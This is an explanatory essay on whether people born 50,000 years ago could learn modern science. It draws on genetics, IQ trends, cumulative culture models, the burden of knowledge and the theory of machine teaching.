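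Tools are weak evidence of mental capacity. The boy in the thought experiment will leave little behind except stone blades, and an archaeologist couldn't tell from them that he could have learned calculus. Early bursts of invention may also have had causes other than a change in mental capacity, such as larger populations. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* recommends no longer dividing early Homo sapiens into "archaic" and "modern" people.

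Living people provide better evidence. Children from any population can learn any language, and people from all over the world have become mathematicians and scientists. The earliest known split between human populations alive today separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's. Miyagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, collected 15 genetic studies of this split and dated it to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. They reason that if the capacity for language had evolved in one branch after the split, some populations today would have no language, or a very different kind of communication. No such population exists, so they conclude that the capacity is at least as old as the split.

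The studies' estimates range from 53,000 to 210,000 years. The argument also assumes that neither branch later passed the capacity to the other, although people from the two branches could have had children together and a very useful gene might have spread that way. But Klein's mutation would have had to reach everyone on every continent within 50,000 years. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, note that new variants have rarely replaced old ones completely in human evolution.

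The same reasoning applies to abilities nobody was using. If people from both branches can learn calculus, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors could have learned it too, more than 100,000 years before anyone invented it.

### The shape of the brain

Fossil skulls are harder to interpret. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz used CT scans to reconstruct the inside of the braincase in 20 Homo sapiens fossils. The oldest, from about 300,000 years ago, held brains as large as ours but longer and flatter. The rounder modern shape developed gradually and reached its present range between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. If a brain's shape affects how it works, the adopted girl might have been born before a change in brain function was complete.

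Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues disputed this in 2022. The brain has almost stopped growing by the time a child's first permanent molars have come through, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. The team found that fossil children from Ethiopia and Israel, who lived roughly 100,000 to 160,000 years ago, had braincases much like those of children today. Only the fossil adults differed from their modern counterparts, so the team attributed the difference to growth of the face, not the brain. Even if they are wrong, nobody knows what a rounder brain would let a person learn that a flatter one would not.

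### What ancient DNA shows

Geneticists can look for inborn change more directly by comparing DNA from skeletons of different ages. They agree that human evolution has not stopped. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, recalls estimating in 2007 that natural selection might have affected one gene in seven over the past 40,000 years. Many of the clearest cases involve diet, disease or skin colour. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution*, a commentary on theories like Klein's, asks whether genetic changes are a cause or a consequence of cultural innovation. Culture came first in the case of milk, because adults who could digest it had a selective advantage only where people kept dairy animals.

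For mental traits, researchers use polygenic scores. They measure millions of genetic variants in many living people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a trait, such as years of schooling. The effects are tiny. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, the first large study of schooling covered about 125,000 people and found three variants, which accounted for about 0.02 per cent of the differences in schooling between people. Later studies of up to three million people found thousands more. To score a person, researchers multiply each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies the person has (none, one or two) and add up the results. Someone with two copies of a variant worth 3 points and one copy of a variant worth −2 scores 4.

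Akbari and colleagues calculated such scores for 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for schooling by 0.63, and the score for household income by 1.12. One standard deviation is a typical difference between a person's score and the average. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago.

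Migration can produce a false trend of this kind, because the average changes when newcomers with different scores arrive. A simple test showed an enormous change in the score for height, but the change vanished once Akbari and colleagues allowed for ancestry. Irving-Pease and colleagues (2024), in *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, likewise traced the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to ancestry rather than selection. The trend in the schooling score remained after this correction. It also appeared with effects estimated in East Asia, where the pattern of ancestry is unrelated to Europe's, and more weakly with effects estimated within families. Selection therefore probably favoured these variants.

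It is much less clear why these variants spread. There were no schools for most of the period, and the variants may have spread because of their other effects. Many of them are also associated with lower body fat, so the advantage could have been better health. Akbari and colleagues divided the schooling score into a part related to cognitive skills and a part related to other traits, and could not tell which part selection had favoured more. They found no trend in the score for brain volume. Hawks adds that a variant in these scores may only be a marker for a neighbouring variant that has the actual effect, and the two may not have occurred together in ancient populations. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide or even reverse a gene's effect, so an effect that geneticists measure in one society may not hold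 in another.

Some commentators have ignored these problems. Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay against racial readings of such research, quotes one who decided that hunter-gatherers were "apparently much duller" than farmers. The figure of 0.74 describes a score, not intelligence. Converting it into IQ points requires assuming that the variants had the same effects in Bronze Age villages as they do in modern cities. Even taken at face value, the figure leaves a large overlap between past and present scores. If scores followed a bell curve and varied as much as they do now, about 23 per cent of people 10,000 years ago would have scored above today's average.

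Casten and colleagues found a different pattern for language. They studied stretches of DNA that changed quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees but before they split from those of Neanderthals, about 600,000 years ago. Variants in these stretches predicted children's language ability but not their non-verbal intelligence. The average score for these variants has stayed level for almost 20,000 years, while the score for the rest of the genome has risen. The most detailed language tests covered only 350 children, though some larger samples gave similar results.

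These ancient genomes come from one part of the world and are less than 20,000 years old. Hawks reports that early work on East Asia shows a similar pattern of selection overall, but DNA survives poorly in hot climates, so Africa will be difficult to study. Over the first 30,000 years of the period, inborn abilities could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### What learning to read does to the brain

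Culture can change a brain without changing any genes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, probably too recent for the brain to have evolved a region for it. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* found no sign that selection had acted on the variants linked to dyslexia as a group over the past 15,000 years. People must therefore read with brain circuits that evolved for other purposes.

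In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Some had never learned to read, some had learned as children and some as adults. In those who could read, a patch on the underside of the left half of the brain responded strongly to written words, and an area that processes speech responded more strongly to spoken sentences. People who had learned as adults showed most of the same changes. The patch also responded slightly less to faces in better readers, possibly because reading had taken over some of its space. But in 2019 Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues found no such reduction in Indian adults, so learning to read may not weaken the patch's response to faces.

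Learning an alphabet also helps people with tasks that involve no print. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to remove the first sound from a spoken nonsense word, as in turning "plig" into "lig". Those who had never learned to read mostly failed, while adults from similar backgrounds who had learned late in life mostly succeeded. A later study found that Chinese adults who could read characters but no alphabet also did badly, so the skill seems to come from learning an alphabet rather than from schooling or reading in general.

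### Rising IQ scores

The effects of culture on general reasoning may be much larger. Publishers of IQ tests set the average score at 100 and have had to reset it from time to time, because for most of the twentieth century each generation did better than the last. In the 1980s, James Flynn documented this trend in 14 countries and found gains of about three points a decade in many of them. At that rate, the average person in 1900 would score about 70 by the standards of 2000, low enough today for a psychologist to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Flynn did not believe that most people in 1900 were disabled, so he inferred that the tests measure something narrower than intelligence.

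Genes cannot change that fast. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg confirmed this in 2018 with the scores of Norwegian men tested for military service. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later, and the same pattern appeared between brothers. Since brothers inherit their genes from the same parents, the cause must be how they grew up.

Flynn attributed the rise in scores to people learning to look at the world through "scientific spectacles". If a tester in 1900 had asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The expected answer would have been that both are mammals. This change in thinking would help explain why scores rose faster on abstract puzzles than on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. Longer schooling and better nutrition probably contributed too.

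Jelte Wicherts and colleagues warned in 2004 that scores from different generations are not strictly comparable, because the gains on individual tests do not follow the pattern that a rise in general ability would produce. Some of the increase may come from familiarity with tests or a greater willingness to guess. Even so, people clearly got better at a kind of abstract problem that matters in science, so their practical capacity rose within a few generations, with almost no change in their genes.

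### Whether people learn how to think

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes the bolder claim that people learn from others some of the mental processes they think with, as well as what to think. Her examples include imitation, language and the ability to work out what other people believe. On her account, evolution gave babies a friendlier temperament than other apes have, a strong interest in faces and voices, and more powerful versions of the learning abilities that many animals have. Babies build the rest, she argues, by interacting with the people around them.

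Some of the best evidence for her view comes from deaf people in Nicaragua, who began to create a new sign language when schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first group of signers had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. These signers were worse than younger ones at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do, even though they were adults with years more experience of other people. Their predictions improved when they later learned more of these signs.

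Critics can point to a 2005 experiment in which Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-old babies a woman looking for a toy. The babies looked longer when her search did not fit her mistaken belief about where the toy was, which suggests that they understood beliefs before anyone could have taught them to. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating results of this kind, so Heyes may still be right about beliefs. Her case is weaker for language, because the Nicaraguan children developed a grammar that no adult had taught them, and the findings of Casten and colleagues are further evidence that people inherit something specific to language.

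### Which version of the claim survives

Natural selection has continued over the past 50,000 years and has probably, for unknown reasons, favoured some genetic variants that are now associated with higher test scores. Human minds may therefore have changed somewhat, but it is much safer to claim that most children born 50,000 years ago could have learned to read, count and reason as children do now, and that some could have become physicists. The best evidence is that living peoples share these abilities even though some of their ancestors separated well before then. Nobody can test a child from that time, but several kinds of indirect evidence support this claim.

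Nobody knows whether as many of those children would have become physicists. Suppose the average for some relevant ability was a quarter of a standard deviation lower than it is now. Fewer than half as many people would then have been more than three standard deviations above today's average. Each generation would have had fewer potential physicists, but what people could learn in principle would have been the same.

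An adult from that time would have a harder start, because she would lack the thinking skills that people gain from reading and schooling. Evidence from the Brazilian and Portuguese adults who learned to read late suggests that she could acquire some of them. If there are useful ways of thinking that nobody has yet invented, people today may also lack skills that they could learn. A psychologist who tested the public in 1900 would have badly underestimated how well their great-grandchildren, with much the same genes, could do on such tests.

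## How knowledge builds up across generations

The adopted girl can become a physicist because about 2,000 generations have lived since her birth parents' time, and many of them added to the knowledge they inherited. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" for this process in 1993, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The process works like a ratchet, which turns forwards but cannot slip back. Someone improves a tool, other people copy the improvement accurately, and the next inventor starts from the improved version.

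Small differences in how accurately people pass on techniques can greatly change how many they accumulate, even if their inventors are equally clever. Suppose each generation invents one new technique and passes on 90 per cent of those it inherited. The stock stops growing at ten, because each generation then loses one technique for every one it gains. If people pass on 99 per cent, the stock can reach 100, and at 99.9 per cent it can reach 1,000.

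### Children, chimpanzees and a puzzle box

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave similar puzzle boxes to children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys to find out what lets knowledge build up across generations. Pushing a door aside earned a small reward, a piece of carrot for the animals or a sticker for the children. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to apple or a better sticker. Turning a dial let it slide further still, to grapes or the best sticker.

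Fifteen of the 35 children, who were three or four years old, solved the third stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours, and none of the capuchins did in 53 hours. Chimpanzees in other groups did little better after watching a trained chimpanzee solve the whole box.

The children helped one another. On 23 occasions one child told another what to do ("push that button there"), and on 215 occasions a child gave away a sticker. The researchers never saw a chimpanzee or capuchin do either. Nine of the 15 children who solved the third stage had received some teaching. Seven of the eight who solved nothing had received no help and had copied little.

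Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture needs teaching, imitation and generosity. That is plausible, but they did not control who received teaching. A child can learn about the dial from a friend only if someone in the group has already worked it out, so a group with one quick child might show both more teaching and more success. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner also questioned whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets. She thought cumulative culture might exist in chimpanzees but be extremely rare.

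### Where other animals stop

Later research supports Horner's caution. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) showed that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they had not managed to invent themselves. *What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News, 2024) reports that humpback whales' songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. The primatologist Christophe Boesch has argued that wild chimpanzees' ways of cracking nuts and extracting honey also developed through successive additions. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that this history is an inference, since nobody observed the additions.

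Chimpanzees may accumulate little knowledge because they are slow to give up a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way of getting a token out of a box and then watched another chimpanzee use a quicker method. Few switched until the researchers made the old method much less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment with American children aged three to five, most of whom switched after seeing the better method.

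Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. They think human culture differs because it is open-ended, whereas animal traditions build up for a while and then run into some constraint. Human culture can accumulate, Morgan says in a SciTechDaily report, "but then it never has to stop". The Open Encyclopedia suggests that this open-endedness may depend on people's ability to set new goals, combine ideas and reason by analogy.

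This does not imply that people can reach every idea, and neither does Boudry and colleagues' argument about combining tools. The only evidence that human culture never has to stop growing is that it has not stopped yet.

### How many learners a skill needs

Cultures can also lose knowledge. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in which a group gradually loses a skill even though every learner copies the best expert available. Alex Mesoudi's *Model 9*, an online tutorial, works through the model.

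Most learners do not quite match the expert. Henrich calls the typical shortfall α, and uses β for how widely the learners' results are spread. The results follow a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a few learners do better than the expert, through luck or insight. If there are N learners, the best result will on average be β(0.577 + ln N) above the most common one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The most common result is α below the old expert. Subtracting α therefore shows how the new best compares with the old best, and since the next generation copies the new best, average skill changes by the same amount:

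change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is 7 and β is 1, only about one learner in 1,100 will outdo the expert. A group of 100 learners loses about 1.8 units of skill in each generation. The group needs about 616 learners to break even, which is fewer than 1,100 because one large improvement can make up for several small losses. If α is 9, it needs about 4,550.

| Learners | Change per generation, easier skill (α = 7) | Change per generation, harder skill (α = 9) |
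|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5,000 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| 10,000 | +2.8 | +0.8 |

A group that shrank from 5,000 learners to 1,000 would keep improving the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. The table also suggests that better teaching could make up for having fewer learners. If it reduced α from 9 to 7, a group of 1,000 could improve a skill it would otherwise lose. Without better teaching, the group would need more than seven times as many learners to get the same benefit.

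### The case of Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had none of the bone tools, fish hooks, nets, spear-throwers or boomerangs that people on the mainland used. Henrich argued that the Tasmanians were just as capable as the mainlanders but too few to maintain the most difficult skills.

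Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. Bone points are the only objects that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. They were easy to make, since someone only had to break a long bone and rub the broken end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which take more skill. If they had been losing their hardest skills, they should have stopped making these before bone points.

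Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best expert. Children in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations of that kind of learning, population size doesn't affect skill.

Evidence from other places is mixed. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) found that islands with fewer people had simpler fishing tools. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complexity in tools or culture. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools or culture, and six found no such effect. In four of those six, only the riskiness of the environment seemed to matter.

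Tasmania therefore looks like a poor example of Henrich's effect, although his arithmetic is sound. The model may fit modern science better than it fits small societies, because a student almost anywhere can now learn from the best textbook in her subject.

### Better wheels without better understanding

People can improve a technology over generations without any of them understanding how it works. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions. The wheel spins up faster if the weights are near the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the downhill side.

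The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts and passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next person. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first person in a chain to 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their attempts, the students judged which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers, and the fifth averaged 4.5.

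In another 14 chains, people could also write down a theory for the next person. This did not make the wheels noticeably faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, and 18 received one that was irrelevant. Those whose theory covered only one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels. A teacher who gives only part of an explanation may therefore make students less likely to find the rest.

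Other researchers disagree about what the experiment shows. A group in Lyon ran a version of it and attributed more to people's reasoning about physical objects. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated it with 90 people in Gothenburg and saw the same general trends. They argue that the experiment records what people do but cannot reveal much about how they think.

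In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested the role of reasoning more directly, with 900 people. Some adjusted a digital wheel. Others adjusted four sliders that paid out according to the same hidden rules, without knowing that a wheel was involved. A third group had sliders with randomly assigned payouts, so there was no pattern to find. Results improved along the chains in all three groups, but people earned more when there was a pattern. They gained most of this advantage early on, and seeing the wheel gave them no further benefit.

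Reasoning therefore speeds up improvement of this kind but is not essential to it. However, the task was easy for trial and error, because it had only 20,736 possible arrangements and people learned at once how well each attempt had worked. Trial and error is much less useful when the early steps bring no reward, as with Deutsch's half-built campfire.

### Inheriting a technique without its explanation

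Many traditional techniques resemble the wheel. People in some societies prepare manioc, a root that can be poisonous, by a long series of steps, and Henrich has argued that they do so safely without knowing what each step is for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts this but points out that copying works only while conditions stay the same. A cook who can no longer get one of the materials has to know what it did before she can choose a substitute. The essay borrows Plato's example of a traveller who knows the way to the city of Larissa but is better off if he also knows why that road leads there. Likewise, people who had only copied an alien's technique might not notice when changed circumstances had made it unsafe.

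People can recover some of the missing reasons by working backwards from a finished object. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports a basket-making experiment in which people were able to improve their baskets without a teacher, and says that someone who finds a discarded tool may be able to work out how its owner made it. This becomes less plausible as an object's workings become harder to see. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review of laboratory research, reports that accumulation is more likely when people can teach or talk to one another. Teaching is probably most valuable for findings that people cannot work out from the result alone, and an alien's best findings might well be of that kind.

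### When learning takes up all the time

Inherited knowledge also takes time to learn. In Henrich's model, a large enough group keeps improving for ever, because a skill is no harder to copy after a thousand improvements than after one. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, assumed instead that learners' losses grow in proportion to the skill they are trying to copy. Skill then rises only until the losses cancel the gains, at a ceiling of β(0.577 + ln N) ÷ α, where N is the number of learners, α is the difficulty of learning the skill and β is how much learners' attempts vary. Going from 100 learners to 10,000 raises this ceiling by 89 per cent, while making the skill half as difficult to learn doubles it.

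In Mesoudi's other model, knowledge is a sequence of ideas that people must learn in order. In one version, everyone has 1,000 units of effort to use in a lifetime. Copying an idea takes 5 units, and trying to invent one takes 10. Someone who has copied 199 ideas has 5 units left, too few to try inventing the next. Progress stops there no matter how many people there are, because each has the same 1,000 units.

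New tools can make learning easier, as printing and the internet did. When Mesoudi added this to the model, knowledge grew slowly at first, then took off, then levelled off again, because he assumed that learning would always take some effort. But in the model, every inventor must also learn the whole sequence. Real inventors can specialise and work with people who know the parts they have skipped.

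### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones looked for signs of this in American patents. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), he reasons that scientists must learn what is already known before they can add to it, and that this takes longer as knowledge grows. Inventors can either study for longer or learn a narrower field and depend on collaborators.

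Jones found that they do both. He used 2.1 million patents granted between 1975 and 1999, and traced the ages of about 55,000 inventors.

- The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade.
- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- Specialisation increased by about 6 per cent a decade, judging by how rarely inventors who worked alone switched fields between one patent and the next.

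The people whose ages he could find were not a random sample, but teams also grew and specialisation also increased within that group.

Jones found that inventors start hardly any later in fields that build on more earlier work, though he had expected them to. In 31 of 36 fields, the average age at first invention was about 29. Average team size varied much more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones suggests that few people would enter a field that demanded many more years of study for the same reward, so inventors in difficult fields learn a smaller part of the subject. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they did not know how to turn it into a working chip and needed Federico Faggin for that.

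Mesoudi, citing other work by Jones, reports that the age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Nobel prize winners also finished their doctorates about four years later by the end of the century. The drop in productivity after 40 did not change, so scientists and inventors started later and did not make up the time at the end of their careers.

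Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found a similar trend everywhere they looked. This fits the burden of knowledge, but it would also happen if researchers made the easier discoveries first. Only the rise in inventors' ages points specifically to longer training.

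### From the research frontier to the classroom

Teaching, by contrast, reduces the time people need to learn what earlier generations discovered. In the 1680s only a few people in the world understood calculus, but British pupils now learn it between the ages of 16 and 18. Mesoudi lists several such cases.

| Mathematics | When people developed it | Age at which British students learn it |
|---|---|---|
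| Counting and arithmetic | about 2000 BC | 5–7 |
| Algebra | 9th century | 11–14 |
| Calculus | 1680s | 16–18 |
| Measure theory (a general theory of length, area and volume) | about 1900 | 22 or older |

Pupils learn these subjects in the order people discovered them, but far faster, partly because teachers leave out the dead ends. Children learn to count in tens without first learning the Babylonians' system of counting in sixties.

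Another reason is that general rules replace separate arguments. Before calculus, mathematicians found the area under the curve y = x² by one argument and the area under y = x³ by another. A pupil now learns to add one to the power and divide by the new power. This turns x² into x³/3, so the area under y = x² between 0 and 3 is 27/3, or 9. The same rule works for x³, x⁴ and so on. It takes up little room in working memory.

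The table also suggests that the shortening has not kept up with the growth of mathematics. Between the ages of about 6 and 17, pupils cover about 3,700 years of mathematical history, or more than 300 years for each year of school. Between 17 and 22, they cover only about 40 years for each year of study. This slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that teaching has become worse, since far more people were doing mathematics in the nineteenth century than in ancient Babylon. But Mesoudi found that British master's students learned no mathematics discovered after about 1900.

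A rough comparison is more encouraging for individual researchers. By Mesoudi's figures, the number of mathematical papers summarised each year grew about elevenfold between 1868 and 1965. Scientists' training got only a few years longer in the twentieth century. Either teachers had greatly shortened the path, or researchers were learning a much smaller share of their subject. The history of calculus shows that teachers can shorten the path, and Jones's patent data suggest that researchers have also narrowed their learning a good deal. Better teaching has therefore nearly kept pace with the growth of knowledge for someone who wants to reach the frontier of one narrow speciality, but it has fallen far behind for anyone who wants to understand a whole science.

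The shortening also depends on people willing to do it. The Marquis de l'Hôpital published a calculus textbook in 1696, only 12 years after Gottfried Leibniz's first paper on calculus, but it took much longer before teachers could explain the subject to a 16-year-old. Making a discovery teachable is part of what Tao calls digestion, and it does not automatically speed up when discovery does.

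## How a more advanced mind could teach a less advanced one

L'Hôpital could write a calculus textbook because his readers already knew French, algebra and geometry. A teacher from a far more advanced civilisation could not count on anything like this. It would need a language it shared with its students and a way to build the concepts they lacked from the ones they had. It would also have to check whether they understood, because students who can repeat a lesson may be unable to use it.

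### Inferential distance

LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts one person must share with another before the point will make sense. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that people systematically underestimate this number. He suggested that this is because humans evolved in bands of at most 200 hunter-gatherers without writing, where everyone had the same background knowledge and speakers hardly ever had to explain more than one new concept at a time. For example, someone who found a new oasis had to say where it was, but not what an oasis was or why anyone would want water.

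The evolutionary story is a guess, but the failure it is meant to explain is familiar. Suppose a biologist says evolution is the simplest explanation of the evidence. A physicist, who knows how well simple theories have done in the past, will find this a powerful argument. Someone without that background may find it only mildly interesting, and the biologist may decide the listener is stupid. Yudkowsky advises starting further back, with something the listener already accepts.

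A teacher who starts far enough back can build each new concept from earlier ones. A student who understands distance and time can learn that speed is the distance covered in each second, then that acceleration is the change in speed in each second, and then that forces make objects accelerate. If her teacher begins with acceleration, she won't understand why "ten metres per second per second" repeats "per second". A finding 100 concepts away may involve no step harder than these. But the teacher has to know which concepts the student lacks, and an advanced mind might skip steps that are obvious to it but would take people years to work out.

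### How few examples a teacher needs

A teacher that shares no language with its students can still show them examples. Computer scientists have worked out how many it needs.

Suppose a warehouse holds a million ropes, numbered from thinnest to thickest. Every rope from a certain number upwards will hold a piano, and every thinner one will snap. A learner working alone can find the cut-off by first testing rope 500,000. If it snaps, the cut-off is higher, so she tests rope 750,000 next. Each test halves the possibilities, so she needs about 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A teacher who already knows the cut-off can show her that rope 314,159 snaps and rope 314,160 holds, and those two examples are enough to identify it.

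*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares these two methods with a third, in which the learner sees examples picked at random. Its formulas give these rough numbers.

| Precision wanted | Random examples | Learner's own questions | Teacher's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 part in 1 million | 1 million | 20 | 2 |
| 1 part in 1 billion | 1 billion | 30 | 2 |

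Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, call the number in the last column the teaching dimension. For each hypothesis the learner might hold, we find the smallest set of examples that rules out all the others. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets. It is two for the ropes and six for a rectangle drawn on a grid. To teach a rectangle of any size, the teacher shows two opposite corners and, for each corner, the two neighbouring points just outside the rectangle.

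Goldman and Kearns also showed that a learner who asks her own questions will, in the worst case, need at least as many questions as the teaching dimension. Being taught can take far fewer examples than discovering, but sometimes it takes just as many. Suppose at most one of the million ropes is faulty. If rope 500 is faulty, the teacher needs to show only that rope. If none is faulty, the teacher has to show all million, because any rope the learner has not seen might be faulty. Ruling out a rare side effect of a drug requires many patients for a similar reason.

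### When no examples are enough

All these results assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner can form. Suppose thickness makes no difference, and hemp ropes hold while cotton ropes snap. The learner has no concept of materials and can consider only thickness cut-offs. When the teacher shows her that rope 10 holds and rope 900,000 snaps, she can tell that no cut-off is right, but further examples will never lead her to the correct rule. She could memorise the result for every rope in the warehouse and still be unable to predict what a new one would do.

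The teacher's best plan is to teach the learner about materials first, which adds the missing hypothesis to her list. Deutsch and those who believe in cognitive closure disagree about whether this could always work for people.

A learner who could consider every rule a computer can follow would find infinitely many that fit any list of examples. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and 8 may think of the even numbers, but "even numbers up to 8, then multiples of 100" fits just as well. She can learn only if she prefers some rules to others. Hernández-Orallo and Telle, in *Finite and Confident Teaching in Expectation*, study learners who prefer rules that a short program can express, and teachers who choose examples with that preference in mind. An alien teacher would need to know which rules seem simple to us, since different ones might seem simple to it.

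Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, describes a student who lacks nearly every hypothesis. In his stories, humans devoted to helping ants can tell them where to find food and where predators are, but cannot explain infectious disease, even while a fungus is wiping out whole colonies. Conitzer is thinking of superintelligent AI teaching humans, and he doubts anyone can be confident that humans are able to understand everything important.

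Ants are an extreme case because nobody can even begin to teach them step by step. Unlike people, they cannot learn a word for "fungus" in one lesson and use it in the next. We can therefore infer little from their failure about where people would get stuck, if anywhere. The stories do suggest what help would still be possible if teaching failed. In one, humans lead infected ants away from the colony, and the ants can recognise the action without knowing the reason for it. An alien could likewise help us with instructions that used only our own concepts.

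### What the teacher has to know about the student

The same example can teach one student and mislead another. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a line that passes through zero, whose slope the student has to estimate from a single point. Say the true slope is 2, so that at distance 1 the line has height 2. A trusting student who sees this point concludes, correctly, that the slope is 2. A cautious student expects lines to be fairly flat and uses this formula instead:

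estimated slope = distance × height ÷ (distance² + 1)

The cautious student concludes that the slope is 1. The teacher could exaggerate by saying that the height is 4, which would bring her estimate to 2, but the trusting student would believe that the slope is 4. An honest teacher could instead show a point further away. At distance 10 the height is 20, and the cautious student's estimate is 200 ÷ 101, or about 1.98.

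A teacher who does not know how cautious a student is can find out by asking her for a prediction. If the student has seen the point at distance 1 and predicts a height of 3 at distance 3, she must think the slope is 1. The teacher can then work out how much the student discounts what she sees. Zhu and colleagues call this probing the student.

Knowing how a student learns also helps someone who wants to deceive her. Zhu and colleagues point out that choosing data to corrupt a spam filter is mathematically a kind of teaching. The attacker sends emails that shift the filter's threshold until certain spam gets through. People who learn from experiments do not face this danger because, as King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, nature is not trying to deceive them. Anyone taught by an alien would therefore be wise to also test some examples they choose themselves.

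### A language that teaches itself

In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published *Lincos*, a language for radio messages to intelligent beings who had never had contact with humans and would have to learn it from the message alone. The message begins with numbers as groups of pulses. The receivers might hear five pulses, an unfamiliar signal and three pulses, then four pulses, the same signal and one pulse. After enough examples, they should guess that the signal means "is greater than". Freudenthal introduces equality and addition in a similar way, and goes on to algebra, logic and the measurement of time.

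He then uses arithmetic to teach words about behaviour. One imaginary character asks another which number gives 10 when multiplied by 4. The second answers 10/4, and the first replies with a new word that means "bad". When the second tries 5/2, the first replies with another new word, which means "good". Because 10/4 is correct but not simplified, the receivers can also learn that "bad" does not mean "false".

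Juba and Williams, in *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners*, turned Freudenthal's project into a mathematical question by asking whether one broadcast could teach every learner with a limited memory, whatever method the learner used. The case of the faulty rope shows how difficult this can be. One learner might suspect rope 700,000 until they see it hold, while another might suspect rope 12. To convince every possible learner that no rope is faulty, the broadcaster has to show all million ropes holding. A private tutor who knows that her student suspects rope 700,000 only has to show that rope.

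Juba and Williams proved that this advantage is general. If a learner with limited memory can learn a rule at all, some fairly short sequence of examples will teach it to that learner. The length of the sequence grows in proportion to the size of the learner's memory multiplied by the length of one example's description. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right sequence, which might require a tutor to know the student's mind in great detail, and it does not apply to a learner who cannot form the rule.

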